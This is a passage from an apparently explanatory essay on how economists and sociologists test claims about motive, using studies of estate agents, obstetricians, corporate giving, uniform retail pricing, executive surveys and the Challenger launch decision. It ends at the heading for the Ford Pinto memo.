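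Bonsall and colleagues have since argued that agencies paid by issuers behave responsibly because they have a reputation to protect, according to Penn State. They may be right, but a reputation also brings in future fees, so a defender of the incentive theory could attribute strict ratings to long-run profit. Jiang and colleagues prevented that defense by predicting that the immediate fee would outweigh reputation on the bonds that brought in the highest fees.

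### Estate agents selling their own homes

Researchers can also compare what experts advise when someone else bears the cost with what they do when they bear it themselves. The expert's knowledge is the same in both cases, so a difference should reflect who bears the cost.

Suppose an estate agent keeps 1.5% of the price of a client's house. Holding out for another $10,000 brings her $150 and may mean two more weeks of showing people around. If the house is her own, she keeps nearly all of the $10,000. An incentive theory predicts that she will advise clients to accept offers she would refuse for her own house, so her own house should take longer to sell and go for a higher price.

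Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for recorded features. The differences were larger where agents had a greater information advantage, as one would expect if clients took poor advice because they could not recognise it.

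The weak point is that agents may own better houses. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, tested this using the written descriptions in house listings. Levitt and Syverson had controlled for 61 words and phrases from such descriptions. Liu and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select more than a thousand that predicted either the price or whether an agent owned the house. For instance, houses with granite worktops or travertine floors sold for more and were more often owned by agents, while houses in need of "TLC" sold for less and seldom belonged to agents.

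Without the descriptions, agents' houses sold for 4.0% more in Phoenix and 3.3% more in Atlanta, much as Levitt and Syverson had found. Adding the descriptions reduced the premium to 1.7% in Phoenix, and the premium in Atlanta was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues then shuffled the descriptions at random among the houses to check whether the premium had fallen only because a thousand extra variables gave the model more to fit. Adding the shuffled descriptions left the premium almost unchanged.

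The time a house takes to sell distinguishes the two explanations better than its price does. An agent who holds out for a better offer has to wait for one, but a better house can sell for more without delay. Liu and colleagues found that agents' homes generally did not stay on the market longer, which favours the explanation that they were better houses.

Liu and colleagues' result seems unlikely to have arisen because sellers can now look up prices online and agents have lost an advantage. The premium without the descriptions had not shrunk, and it grew over the years they studied, so better houses would have to have replaced bad advice as its cause by about the same amount. A stronger objection is that some of the improvements may be part of the effect. Agents may know that a new worktop pays for itself and install one before selling their own home, but not bother to tell their clients.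 If so, removing the value of the worktop from the comparison also removes a real consequence of the incentive.

The later published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), also concluded that earlier studies had mistaken differences between houses for the effect of incentives. The 1.7% premium that remained in Phoenix could come from bad advice or from features that nobody wrote down. In one test, even the words that the procedure had rejected lowered the Phoenix premium from 3.5% to 2.9%, so the descriptions evidently contained many small clues to quality.

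### Doctors delivering other doctors' babies

A study of childbirth separates incentive from knowledge more successfully, because both varied. American obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and the operation often takes less of their time. Medicare, the public insurance programme, paid them an average of $2,295 for a caesarean and $1,926 for a vaginal birth. The decision to stop a labour and operate is often a matter of judgement, and most patients can't assess it for themselves, though patients who are doctors often can.

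Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, described the obstetrician's choice with a small model. Each patient has some level of medical need for a caesarean, and there is a cut-off above which operating is best for her health. An obstetrician gains π from operating but dislikes having an informed patient recognise bad advice. In the simplest version of the model, the obstetrician recommends surgery when the patient's need exceeds

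best cut-off − π(1 − p) / 2p

where p is the chance that the patient knows what she needs. If the operation pays no extra, π is zero and the obstetrician uses the best cut-off. The same happens if the patient is certain to know, because 1 − p is then zero. Between those extremes, the obstetrician operates too readily, and raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 removes about nine tenths of the distortion. If operating costs the obstetrician money, π is negative and there will be too few caesareans.

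Some hospitals in California belong to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that in this case also runs the hospitals. The HMO pays nearly all its doctors a salary and bears the cost of every operation, so it has a reason to avoid caesareans. The model therefore predicts that mothers who aren't doctors will have fewer caesareans in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, while mothers who are doctors will have them at about the same rate in both.

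Johnson and Rehavi linked the state's birth records for 1996 to 2005 with its register of doctors. They looked at first births to mothers aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. These were the shares who had caesareans:

| | Mother is a doctor | Mother is not a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| HMO's hospitals | 31.0% | 26.1% |
| Other hospitals | 27.4% | 29.1% |

After adjusting for age, health and other differences, they found that doctors who gave birth in the other hospitals were 2.1 percentage points, or 7%, less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers. Mothers who were not doctors were almost 5 points less likely to have one in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere. For doctors, the adjusted rates were about the same in both places, as the model predicted. That last result is imprecise because only 520 doctors gave birth in the HMO's hospitals, and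 it is compatible with a true difference of three points in either direction.

Two rival explanations each fit only part of the table. A hospital policy against caesareans could explain why ordinary patients had fewer in the HMO's hospitals, but it should also have reduced the rate among patients who were doctors. If doctors disliked surgery, that could explain why they had fewer caesareans than other patients elsewhere, but they should then have had fewer in the HMO's hospitals too.

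Johnson and Rehavi tested the role of knowledge in Texas, where they could identify many doctors' specialties. Mothers who were doctors in fields relevant to childbirth or surgery were about 4 percentage points less likely than non-doctors to have a caesarean, compared with only about 1 point for doctors in other fields. If obstetricians were simply deferring to colleagues, or were less afraid that a colleague would sue, the mother's specialty should not have mattered much.

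Other evidence counts against particular rival explanations. Self-employed women in general had about as many caesareans as other educated women, which makes it less likely that doctors avoid them because time away from a medical practice is expensive. The difference between doctors and other mothers persisted among women in the same hospital, at 1.7 percentage points, so it is not just a result of doctors choosing better hospitals. It also remained among Texan patients of the same obstetrician, though this result is less certain. Doctors had fewer infections and serious tears, and their babies were less likely to need a breathing tube, so they were not taking greater risks to avoid surgery.

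Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out professional courtesy, such as an obstetrician spending more unpaid time with a colleague. They also could not separate the effect of the hospitals' financial incentives from that of the doctors', because both had reason to avoid caesareans in the HMO and both usually gained from them in the other hospitals.

If the incentive explains the whole 5-point difference among ordinary patients, it was a primary driver of about one in six of their caesareans outside the HMO's hospitals. By comparison, at least four in five of the auditors' false readings in Gujarat depended on their incentives. So although money affected the overall caesarean rate, it is unlikely to explain any particular operation. The study also doesn't show that any obstetrician knowingly put money ahead of a patient. The cases were ambiguous, and a small preference for the more convenient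 answer could produce the same figures even if no obstetrician was an amoral calculator.

### How much corporate giving is political

For the rating agencies and the obstetricians, the main question was whether money had changed a decision. When a company makes thousands of similar decisions, it can be more useful to estimate how many of them, or what share of the spending, a motive explains.

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examines whether large American companies use their charitable foundations to win favour with members of Congress. A member likes to be associated with good works in her district, so a gift to a local charity might help. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman on the committee that dealt with financial services. Walmart was fighting the card companies over fees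 at the time. But Walmart gives to a great many charities, so this one gift is weak evidence that it was seeking Baca's favour.

Bertrand and colleagues used changes in committee seats as a natural experiment. For each company and legislator, they counted the issues the company lobbied on that the legislator's committees also covered. When that number rose, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the legislator's district. They compared each company's giving to a district with its giving there in other years, so a company's lasting attachment to a place can't explain the result. They also allowed for changes in a district, such as a flood, that might attract donations from every company. When a legislator left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered, as one would expect if her replacement began with less influence.

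To estimate how much of the giving was political, they used a second kind of spending as a yardstick. Companies' political action committees (PACs) donate to election campaigns, and Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all of this money was political. A 10% rise in the number of shared issues went with a rise of about 6.4% in PAC donations but only 0.4% in charitable giving. If all the charitable giving had been political, it should have responded as strongly as the PAC donations did. It responded about one sixteenth as strongly, so they inferred that about one sixteenth of it was political:

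0.040 / 0.637 = 6.3%

For a foundation that gives $1,000 to a district, this means about $63 is political. When the shared issues rise by 10%, the $63 grows by 6.4%, or $4, and the other $937 stays the same. The total therefore rises by 0.4%, which matches the observed increase.

The share is small, but American companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so it comes to about $1.1 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year.

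The calculation depends on the strong assumption that a useful committee seat increases the effectiveness of charitable gifts and campaign donations equally. If the seat increases the value of a campaign donation twice as much as that of a charitable gift, the political share doubles to 12.6%. Bertrand and colleagues reported estimates of up to 15.9% with other statistical models, and their 2018 working paper put the share at 7.1%. A range of a twentieth to a sixth is a fairer summary than 6.3%.

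The method also detects only political giving that follows committee seats. A company that donates everywhere to be on good terms with politicians in general would appear to have no political motive. The remaining 94% is not necessarily altruistic, since a foundation may also give to impress customers or recruits, or to support causes that the chief executive's spouse likes. Still, the estimate is strong evidence against the view that corporate charity is mostly a way of buying legislators, and equally against the view that politics plays no part in it.

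### Readers' tastes and owners' politics in the news

Profit is sometimes the innocent explanation for what a company does. When a newspaper leans right, critics may suspect its owner of spreading his own views, but he may instead be selling readers what they want. A conservative paper in a conservative town is consistent with both explanations.

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of more than 400 American daily newspapers by comparing their wording with that of members of Congress. Frequent use of "death tax", for example, suggested a Republican slant, and "estate tax" a Democratic one. Newspapers in conservative areas used more Republican phrases, and readers were more likely to buy a newspaper whose slant matched their politics. Because a newspaper might have made its readers conservative, Gentzkow and Shapiro also predicted readers' politics from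 local churchgoing, which a newspaper's wording is unlikely to affect.

Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in newspapers' slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro accounted for where newspapers were sold, two with the same owner were hardly more alike than two with different owners. On average, newspapers' slant was close to the slant that would have earned the most. If owners imposed their politics, we would expect each chain to have a recognisable slant of its own, whatever its readers thought.

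But this study compared newspapers at one point in time, not before and after a change of owner. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) examines such a change in television, using local stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. It compares them with other stations in the same cities, which had the same potential viewers. After the purchase, Sinclair's new stations covered more national politics and less local politics, their coverage moved to the right, and their audiences shrank slightly.

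If Sinclair had been responding to local demand, its audiences should have grown or at least held steady. The loss of viewers counts against a theory that it sought profit through larger audiences, but not against a theory that it sought profit through lower costs, because a company can produce a national story once and broadcast it on dozens of stations. Lower costs explain why the stations carried more national news, but a centrally produced story could as easily have leaned left or not at all. The move to the right therefore needs another explanation, most obviously the owners' politics. But Sinclair was also asking federal regulators to approve a much larger purchase at the time, and may have hoped that friendly coverage of a Republican administration would help. Its internal messages would be better evidence on that point than its ratings.

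The two studies are compatible. Most newspaper owners may give their audiences what they want while one television company does not, and a single owner of that kind would barely change an average over hundreds of papers.

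## Asking managers and checking whether their decisions maximise profit

When there is no natural experiment to study, the simplest way to find out why managers do something is to ask them. In the 1930s, economists asked managers about their firms' prices, and the answers did not match the economists' theory.

According to the theory, a profit-maximising firm expands its output until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Suppose a furniture maker could sell one more table a week, which would add $50 to its revenue and $40 to its spending on wood and labour. It should make the table regardless of its rent, because the rent is the same either way.

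Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, economists at Oxford, questioned 38 firms and published the results in 1939. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997) recounts that a high proportion of the firms used what Hall and Hitch called full-cost pricing. A furniture maker using this method would work out the average cost of a table at the workshop's usual output, including a share of the rent, and then add a percentage. Hall and Hitch thought this rule could maximise profit only by accident. They argued that firms used it because producers cannot know how much they would sell at other prices.

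The 38 firms were not a representative sample, but later evidence supports the finding. Altomonte and his colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 14,000 European firms, and about 75% of those that set their own prices reported adding a mark-up to total costs. In American industry data, prices followed the cost of materials less closely where rent and other fixed costs were likely to matter more, as they should if firms base prices on total cost.

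The American economist Richard Lester asked about jobs instead of prices. Around 1940 a new minimum wage made labour in the South more expensive relative to the North, yet employment in some industries grew more in the South. In 1946 Lester published the results of a questionnaire on how companies responded when their costs rose relative to their competitors'. Their most common response was to become more efficient, followed by installing labour-saving equipment, selling harder, and changing prices or quality. Cutting output and employment, the response that standard theory predicted, came last.

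Lester inferred that these firms had been passing up profit, since a firm that finds ways to be more efficient after a wage rise could probably have found them earlier. That doesn't follow for the equipment, because a machine that saves ten hours of work may be worth buying only after wages rise. None of these managers had denied wanting profit. Their answers are much stronger evidence against the claim that managers make the economists' calculation than against the claim that they are trying to make money.

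### Behaving "as if"

Fritz Machlup, an economist who defended the standard theory, answered both studies in 1946. He distrusted questionnaires, partly because businesspeople and economists use the same words differently. He also argued that the answers refuted only the simplest textbook model, in which a firm faces perfect competition and maximises short-run profit. He thought they were consistent with almost any other model of profit-seeking. For instance, firms in a cartel might all use the same cost formula to set the same price.

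Machlup was right about the logic, but his defence left few observations that could contradict the theory. He held that the relevant costs and revenues were the ones the manager perceived, so a decision that looked unprofitable might only reflect an unusual guess about demand. By 1955 he was treating profit maximisation as fixed, while economists could choose the other assumptions to suit the problem, such as how much competition a firm faced and how far ahead it looked. He did not think economists needed to check even these assumptions. He also maintained that the theory was meant only to predict whether prices, output and employment would rise or fall. Mongin points out that Lester's evidence had challenged just this kind of prediction.

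Milton Friedman made the best-known defence of assuming that firms maximise profit in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, and that the realism of its assumptions is largely irrelevant. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, because air barely affects its fall. Similarly, the theory can predict well if firms merely behave as if they maximised profit. Friedman compared them to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics. He also argued that firms which strayed far from maximising profit would not survive, much as Alchian had argued about selection.

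The billiards player is a good answer to Hall and Hitch, because people can be skilled at getting what they want without being able to explain how. But Friedman also suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one were seeking the most sunlight. Unlike the billiards player, who wants to pot the ball, leaves don't want anything. If a theory of the firm works only in the way the theory of leaves does, its success isn't evidence about what managers want. That may not matter to an economist forecasting the price of steel, but someone who defends profit maximisation this way has given up the claim that managers acted for the money.

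Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, objected that a successful prediction confirms a hypothesis less if the assumptions behind it are false. Evidence about what managers want therefore remains relevant, and it is the main evidence we need for a claim about motive.

### Executives who would sacrifice value

An answer is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the person giving it. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said their company would give up at least a small amount of value to avoid reported profits that rise and fall from one period to the next. To reach a quarterly earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research and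 maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value, both of which are legal.

One of the survey's questions resembles the but-for test. It described a project that would return 16% to a company whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth doing. The question varied only in how the company's earnings compared with analysts' forecast. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) reports that when the company could take on the project and still meet the forecast exactly, the average answer was an 80% chance that it would go ahead. When the same project would make the company miss the forecast by 10 cents a share, the average fell to 59%.

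The project's return and risk had not changed, so this is fairly direct evidence against the theory that managers maximise the value of the firm. The results also don't fit a theory that managers care only about hitting the forecast. When the company was going to miss by 50 cents even without the project, rejecting it could not save the target, but the chance of going ahead was still only 52%, so executives apparently cared about the size of a miss too.

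These decisions were hypothetical, but some of the executives interviewed described real ones. One company had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them. It went ahead with only two because the chief financial officer worried about missing the next few quarters' targets.

The executives' reasons suggest they were partly protecting themselves. Seventy-seven percent agreed that meeting targets helped the management team's reputation outside the company, and one interviewee said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Bonuses seemed to matter less. Only 40% agreed that meeting targets helped employees earn them, and 30% disagreed. Several executives explained that the targets for bonuses were higher than the analysts' forecasts, so meeting a forecast did not guarantee a bonus. These answers fit an incentive theory about careers better than one about bonuses, though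 executives may also have been less willing to admit that bonuses motivated them.

If managers sacrifice value to protect their careers, chief executives close to retirement should be less willing to do so. The survey gives this some support. At companies whose chief executive was at least 60, 45.7% of respondents would delay a project to meet a target, compared with 58.5% at companies with younger chief executives. But the difference was only weakly significant, and both groups were about equally likely to cite the management team's reputation as a reason to meet targets.

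The main rival explanation is that executives were protecting the share price, which 82% also gave as a reason. Many of them thought the sacrifice did less harm than missing a forecast, because investors react so badly to a miss. If they were right, smoothing earnings helped shareholders who planned to sell soon, as well as the executives' careers. But 59% of respondents at companies without publicly traded shares would also delay a project, so the share price can't be the whole explanation. Executives there worried more about breaking the terms of their loans.

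Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, so 78% may not be accurate for companies in general. Graham and colleagues also acknowledged that executives might repeat what they had learned in business school. But an executive who always maximised his company's value would have little reason to say that he didn't, so the admission is more convincing than a denial would have been. The survey is therefore evidence against the theory that managers maximise the firm's value. It also supports, less strongly, the theory that they protect their own payoff.

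### The same price in every shop

Managers' decisions can be evidence of their aims even if the managers can't describe them accurately. Profit maximisation makes an exact prediction about prices:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / ε

Here marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The economists who argued about full-cost pricing knew this formula. Richard Heflebower's report to a 1953 conference persuaded most of his American colleagues that full-cost pricing was compatible with profit maximisation, partly because firms' mark-ups varied with demand. But Mongin notes that Heflebower didn't attempt even a rough test of whether the mark-ups varied by the amount that would maximise profit.

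DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, ran such a test on American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains. They used price and sales records to estimate how sensitive customers were to price at each shop. Sensitivity varied a great deal within chains, so the formula implies that a chain should charge more in some shops than in others, but most chains charged nearly the same price in all their shops.

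Suppose a chain has two shops and pays $1 for each jar of sauce. The elasticity of demand is 2 in the first shop and 3 in the second, and each sells 100 jars at $1.67, the most profitable single price. If the chain sets a separate price in each shop, the formula gives $2.00 for the first and $1.50 for the second.

| | Profit in first shop | Profit in second shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.67 in both shops | $66.67 | $66.67 | $133.33 |
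| $2.00 and $1.50 | $69.44 | $68.59 | $138.03 |

Charging one price costs this chain about 3% of the profit it could make. Using the same kind of comparison, DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million in profit a year.

Differences in average prices between chains were broadly what the estimates of customers' price sensitivity implied. If the estimates were mostly noise, they would not have predicted those differences so well. This is evidence against one possible defence of profit maximisation, that the estimates are wrong. They could be wrong because, for example, people stock up when a price is briefly low, which can make them look more sensitive than they would be to a lasting change.

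Other defences accept the estimates but add a cost or benefit that the calculation left out:

- **Brand image and fairness.** Customers may resent paying more than people in the next town. People in the industry often mentioned brand image to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, but their remarks don't show that the resentment would cost a chain $16 million a year.
- **Softer competition.** A chain that commits to one price everywhere can't easily undercut a local rival, so the rival may charge more too. The $16 million estimate doesn't count this benefit. If this were the reason, chains should vary their prices more among shops that have no nearby competitors.
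- **Managers can't measure local demand well enough.** This was Hall and Hitch's explanation for full-cost pricing. Hitsch (2021) and his co-authors found support for it in the sales of nearly 50,000 products at 17,184 American shops. Even with these data, they had difficulty telling the effects of prices in one shop from those in another, and managers told them that pricing by shop was hard to carry out.
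- **Inertia.** Managers may keep to one price because they always have, or because changing the system would be a lot of work for them. People in the industry often mentioned this as well.

*Uniform Pricing Within and Across Regions* (Daruich and Kozlowski, 2019) found that prices varied little within Argentine grocery chains and hardly responded to regional economic conditions. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to American law or custom explains uniform pricing. But inertia, fairness and poor information could operate in either country, so the Argentine data can't distinguish between them.

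The lost profit doesn't look like generosity either. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, uniform prices probably make poorer households pay more relative to richer ones than they would if each shop charged its most profitable price.

### A car-rental company tests its own prices

A company can answer some of these questions by trying a different price. In *The Flat Rental Puzzle*, Cho and Rust (2010) studied a large car-rental company that charged the same for an older car as for a nearly new one. Like most of its competitors, it also replaced its cars early, although cars lose value fastest when they are new. Their model, built from the company's contracts and operating records, predicted that the company would make more money if it kept its cars about twice as long and discounted the older ones. The predicted gain in profit ranged from 6% to more than 140%, depending on the type of car.

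The company was already earning a 50% annual return on its cars before tax, so its managers had some reason to trust their own judgement. They worried that most customers would switch to the discounted cars, reducing total revenue, and that renting out old cars would harm the company's goodwill and reputation for quality. The company had once tried taking 20% off the price of any car more than two years old, but stopped because too many customers chose the older cars. Cho and Rust had no data from that trial, and the fact that many customers chose the older cars doesn't show that the discount lost money.

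In the *Report on “The Flat Rental Puzzle”*, a referee for the journal observed that economists traditionally respond to such a puzzle by looking for a model in which the firm's behaviour is optimal. Cho and Rust suggested instead that the company was making a mistake, and they persuaded it to run an experiment. The journal's editor, Andrea Prat, would publish the paper only if it reported meaningful results from the experiment.

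The experiment lasted five months and covered more than 4,500 rentals at four locations. Discounts on older cars ranged from 10% to 40%, depending on what other discounts a customer could get, and on average the price of an older car fell by 13%. Revenue from older cars quadrupled, while revenue from newer cars fell by 16%. Total revenue rose because the older cars had been bringing in more than 5.3 cents for every dollar from the newer ones, which was enough for the gain to exceed the loss (3 × 5.3 ≈ 16). Cho and Rust calculated that keeping the cars twice as long would also cut replacement costs by nearly 40%.

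The managers correctly predicted that customers would switch to older cars, but were wrong that this would reduce revenue, at least at these four locations. Five months is too short to rule out a slow loss of goodwill, but customers had little to resent because they could still rent a new car at full price. Avoiding the discounts would maximise long-run profit only if the discounts destroyed enough goodwill to outweigh gains of this size.

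The experiment is good evidence that the company had not been maximising its profit, but it hardly counts against the theory that its managers wanted to, since nearly all their reported worries were about losing money. A firm can also fail Varian's test because its managers misjudge what is profitable. If the managers had kept the old prices after seeing convincing evidence that discounts were more profitable, a mistake would have become a less plausible explanation and some other motive a more plausible one.

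### A pledge to serve everyone

Some companies deny that profit for shareholders is their main aim. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. In it, 181 chief executives committed to leading their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. The group's previous statement, from 1997, had put shareholders first.

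In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita looked for signs that the pledge was meant to change anything. They reasoned that a chief executive who intended to change the company's purpose would ask the board to approve the pledge. They wrote to the companies whose chief executives had signed, and 48 replied. Only one said its board had approved the decision to sign.

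*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examined the documents of more than a hundred of these companies over the two years after the pledge. Many had updated their governance guidelines, but generally without improving the position of employees or other stakeholders, and most of the guidelines still put shareholders first. The companies also continued to pay directors in ways that tied their wealth to the share price. When shareholders proposed measures to carry out the pledge, most of the companies replied that signing it had not required any changes.

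Bebchuk and Tallarita were already critics of stakeholder governance, which is a reason to check their reading of the documents. A better objection is that a chief executive who believed the company already served its stakeholders would have seen nothing for the board to approve. The missing votes are about as likely if the signatories were sincere but complacent as if they only wanted good publicity, so the votes don't show which is true. They are mainly evidence against the claim that the pledge marked a change of direction. Most of the companies also didn't answer the letter, and those that had consulted their boards might have been keener to reply, so the true share that consulted them may be even lower.

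Another objection is that formal rules are a poor guide to conduct, since a company can raise wages without rewriting its guidelines. Decisions in which helping employees costs shareholders money would be more informative. The sale of a company is a good example, because the directors who sell it will usually not be around to profit from the employees' goodwill. But in many American states the law requires directors to seek the best price for shareholders when they sell a company for cash, so even directors who cared about employees might do little for them.

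Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita avoided this problem in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021) by studying sales to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider groups other than shareholders. In more than a hundred sales, the companies' leaders obtained gains for shareholders and often for themselves, but very little protection for employees. These sales took place before the Business Roundtable's pledge, but *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), by the same authors, found a similar pattern in large acquisitions announced after it, during the pandemic. Leaders who valued employees' interests as much as shareholders' would probably have accepted a lower price in return for promises about jobs, at least where the law allowed it.

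## Internal documents: the Challenger launch and the Ford Pinto memo

Internal documents seem to be the best evidence of executives' motives, because executives may tell each other things that they wouldn't tell a researcher or sign in public. Documents about the space shuttle Challenger and the Ford Pinto became standard examples of managers knowingly risking lives for money, but researchers who later studied more of the record in each case came to a different conclusion.

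### The amoral calculator

The Challenger launch and the Ford Pinto memo both seem to be about amoral calculators, managers who break rules whenever they expect to profit. Robert Kagan and John Scholz set out this model in 1984. Suppose ignoring a safety rule would save a company $1 million but carry a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so an amoral calculator ignores the rule. If inspectors raise the chance of a fine to 30%, the expected fine is $1.5 million, and the manager obeys.

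Kagan and Scholz described two rivals to this model. Some managers break rules because they think the rules are unreasonable, and others because they are incompetent and misunderstand what the law requires. A higher fine should do little to make a company follow a rule that nobody there has heard of. The calculator has to know that he is doing wrong and weigh what he might gain and lose, so a complete record of his thinking would show both the knowledge and the weighing.

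The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that people had "often invoked or assumed" this model but seldom tested it. She said this was because researchers can rarely watch anyone decide to break the law. Many studies had found that companies under financial strain break the law more often. That fits the model, but figures for whole companies don't show what any manager was thinking. The model does fit some cases well. For example, executives in a famous price-fixing conspiracy among makers of heavy electrical equipment admitted they had known it was illegal.

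Other evidence was less favourable to the theory. In 1989, Peter Grabosky reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found signs in only two that officials had carefully weighed costs and benefits. The true share could be higher, because companies may calculate more than public bodies do and some officials may have calculated without leaving a trace. Other researchers followed white-collar offenders for 126 months after their release and found no sign that prison had deterred them from reoffending.

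When researchers asked managers about imaginary offences, the threat of punishment affected their answers in some situations. But the researchers had told the managers that the act was illegal and what consequences they might face. Vaughan objected that managers are seldom told these things at work, so the surveys assumed knowledge that the model's supporters need to show managers have.

### What the theory predicted about Challenger

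Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold might affect the seals. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and NASA launched at 36°F.

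NASA is a public agency with no shareholders, but it had a financial motive to fly often. Congress had cut its funding, and the shuttle programme relied on income from launching commercial satellites. A presidential commission reported that managers had broken rules about passing safety concerns up the hierarchy. Vaughan was looking for a case of organisational misconduct at the time, and she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that this one seemed to involve "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

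If that was right, the documents should have shown that managers knew the launch was likely to be disastrous, broke NASA's safety rules and hid the problem to keep to the schedule. Vaughan went through the commission's material in the National Archives, which held more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. The commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used, and so misunderstood how they made decisions.

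This finding removed the main evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, but it doesn't refute the model by itself. A manager can endanger people without breaking a rule, and a calculating manager would probably prefer not to break one. The history of how engineers had judged the risk is better evidence.

### How the risk became acceptable

Nobody had flown boosters like these before, and NASA meant to recover and reuse them, so engineers expected some damage. Most flights caused none. When the engineers found damage, they first treated it as an increased risk. Then they looked for the cause, which usually seemed peculiar to that flight, and fixed it. They calculated that the boosters could tolerate that kind of damage and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next few flights often went well. The next time they found damage, they judged it against a standard that already allowed for the earlier damage.

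Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable to the people who made it, though nobody would have agreed at the start to accept so much damage. Senior officials could have stopped the process, but they depended on the booster engineers to tell them which of the shuttle's 60 million parts were dangerous. Those engineers and their managers kept recommending that the shuttle fly.

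The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument. The managers challenged the engineers more harshly than usual. Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk privately, and when they returned, their managers recommended launching. People at the other sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be stopped.

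According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the discussion expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators plotted temperature against damage for every earlier flight and found a clear link with cold. NASA and Thiokol already had the data, but nobody had plotted it this way.

The incentives also count against the theory that managers knowingly accepted a disaster. Waiting for a warmer day would have done NASA far less harm than losing a shuttle, which stopped all flights for more than two and a half years. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have waited if he had thought the seals were likely to fail. The amoral calculator model can therefore explain the launch only if the managers thought the risk was small. Vaughan's account explains how they came to think so.

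Money still has a place in that account. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged the engineers and managers from halting flights for the long tests that might have explained the damage, and Thiokol rushed its charts to meet the deadline for expensive launch preparations. Vaughan wrote that pressure to keep flying "played a critical role in the fatal decision". With enough money to ground the shuttle for a year, NASA might well have done so, and Challenger might not have flown that day. Money could then pass the but-for test even though nobody had knowingly traded lives for it, so evidence against an amoral calculator is not necessarily evidence against an incentive theory.

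### Culture or power

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, objected that Vaughan used culture, rather than power, to explain the launch decision. He thought the engineers' shared beliefs mattered less than their managers' power to overrule them.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, and their superiors reversed the recommendation. In the company's private discussion, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. A shared belief that the risk was acceptable can't fully explain the decision if the people who knew most about the seals no longer shared it.

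The earlier years support Vaughan, because the engineers had joined in recommending flight after flight. If managers had simply been imposing the schedule on reluctant engineers, the files should instead contain a series of objections that managers overruled. Perrow could reply that the engineers knew what their superiors wanted to hear. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, such as engineers giving stricter advice on flights that nobody was in a hurry to launch. Otherwise both objections and their absence would confirm that power was to blame.

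Vaughan's own account has a similar weakness. She described NASA's culture as a mixture of technical rigour, concern about cost, and obedience to procedure. If NASA had postponed the launch, rigour could have explained that just as well. She also thought that the pressure to keep flying affected people "at a prerational level", so they might never have mentioned or even noticed it, which makes its influence hard to rule out.

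But parts of Vaughan's account were testable. A memo showing that managers expected the seals to fail, or had skipped a report the rules required, would have counted heavily against it. Her conclusion is also more credible because she had expected to find misconduct. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart after foam insulation struck its wing. The investigation reached conclusions like hers, but she took part in it, which weakens its support for her account. It also doesn't help much in choosing between her account and Perrow's, since managers had power over engineers in both cases.

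### The Pinto memo

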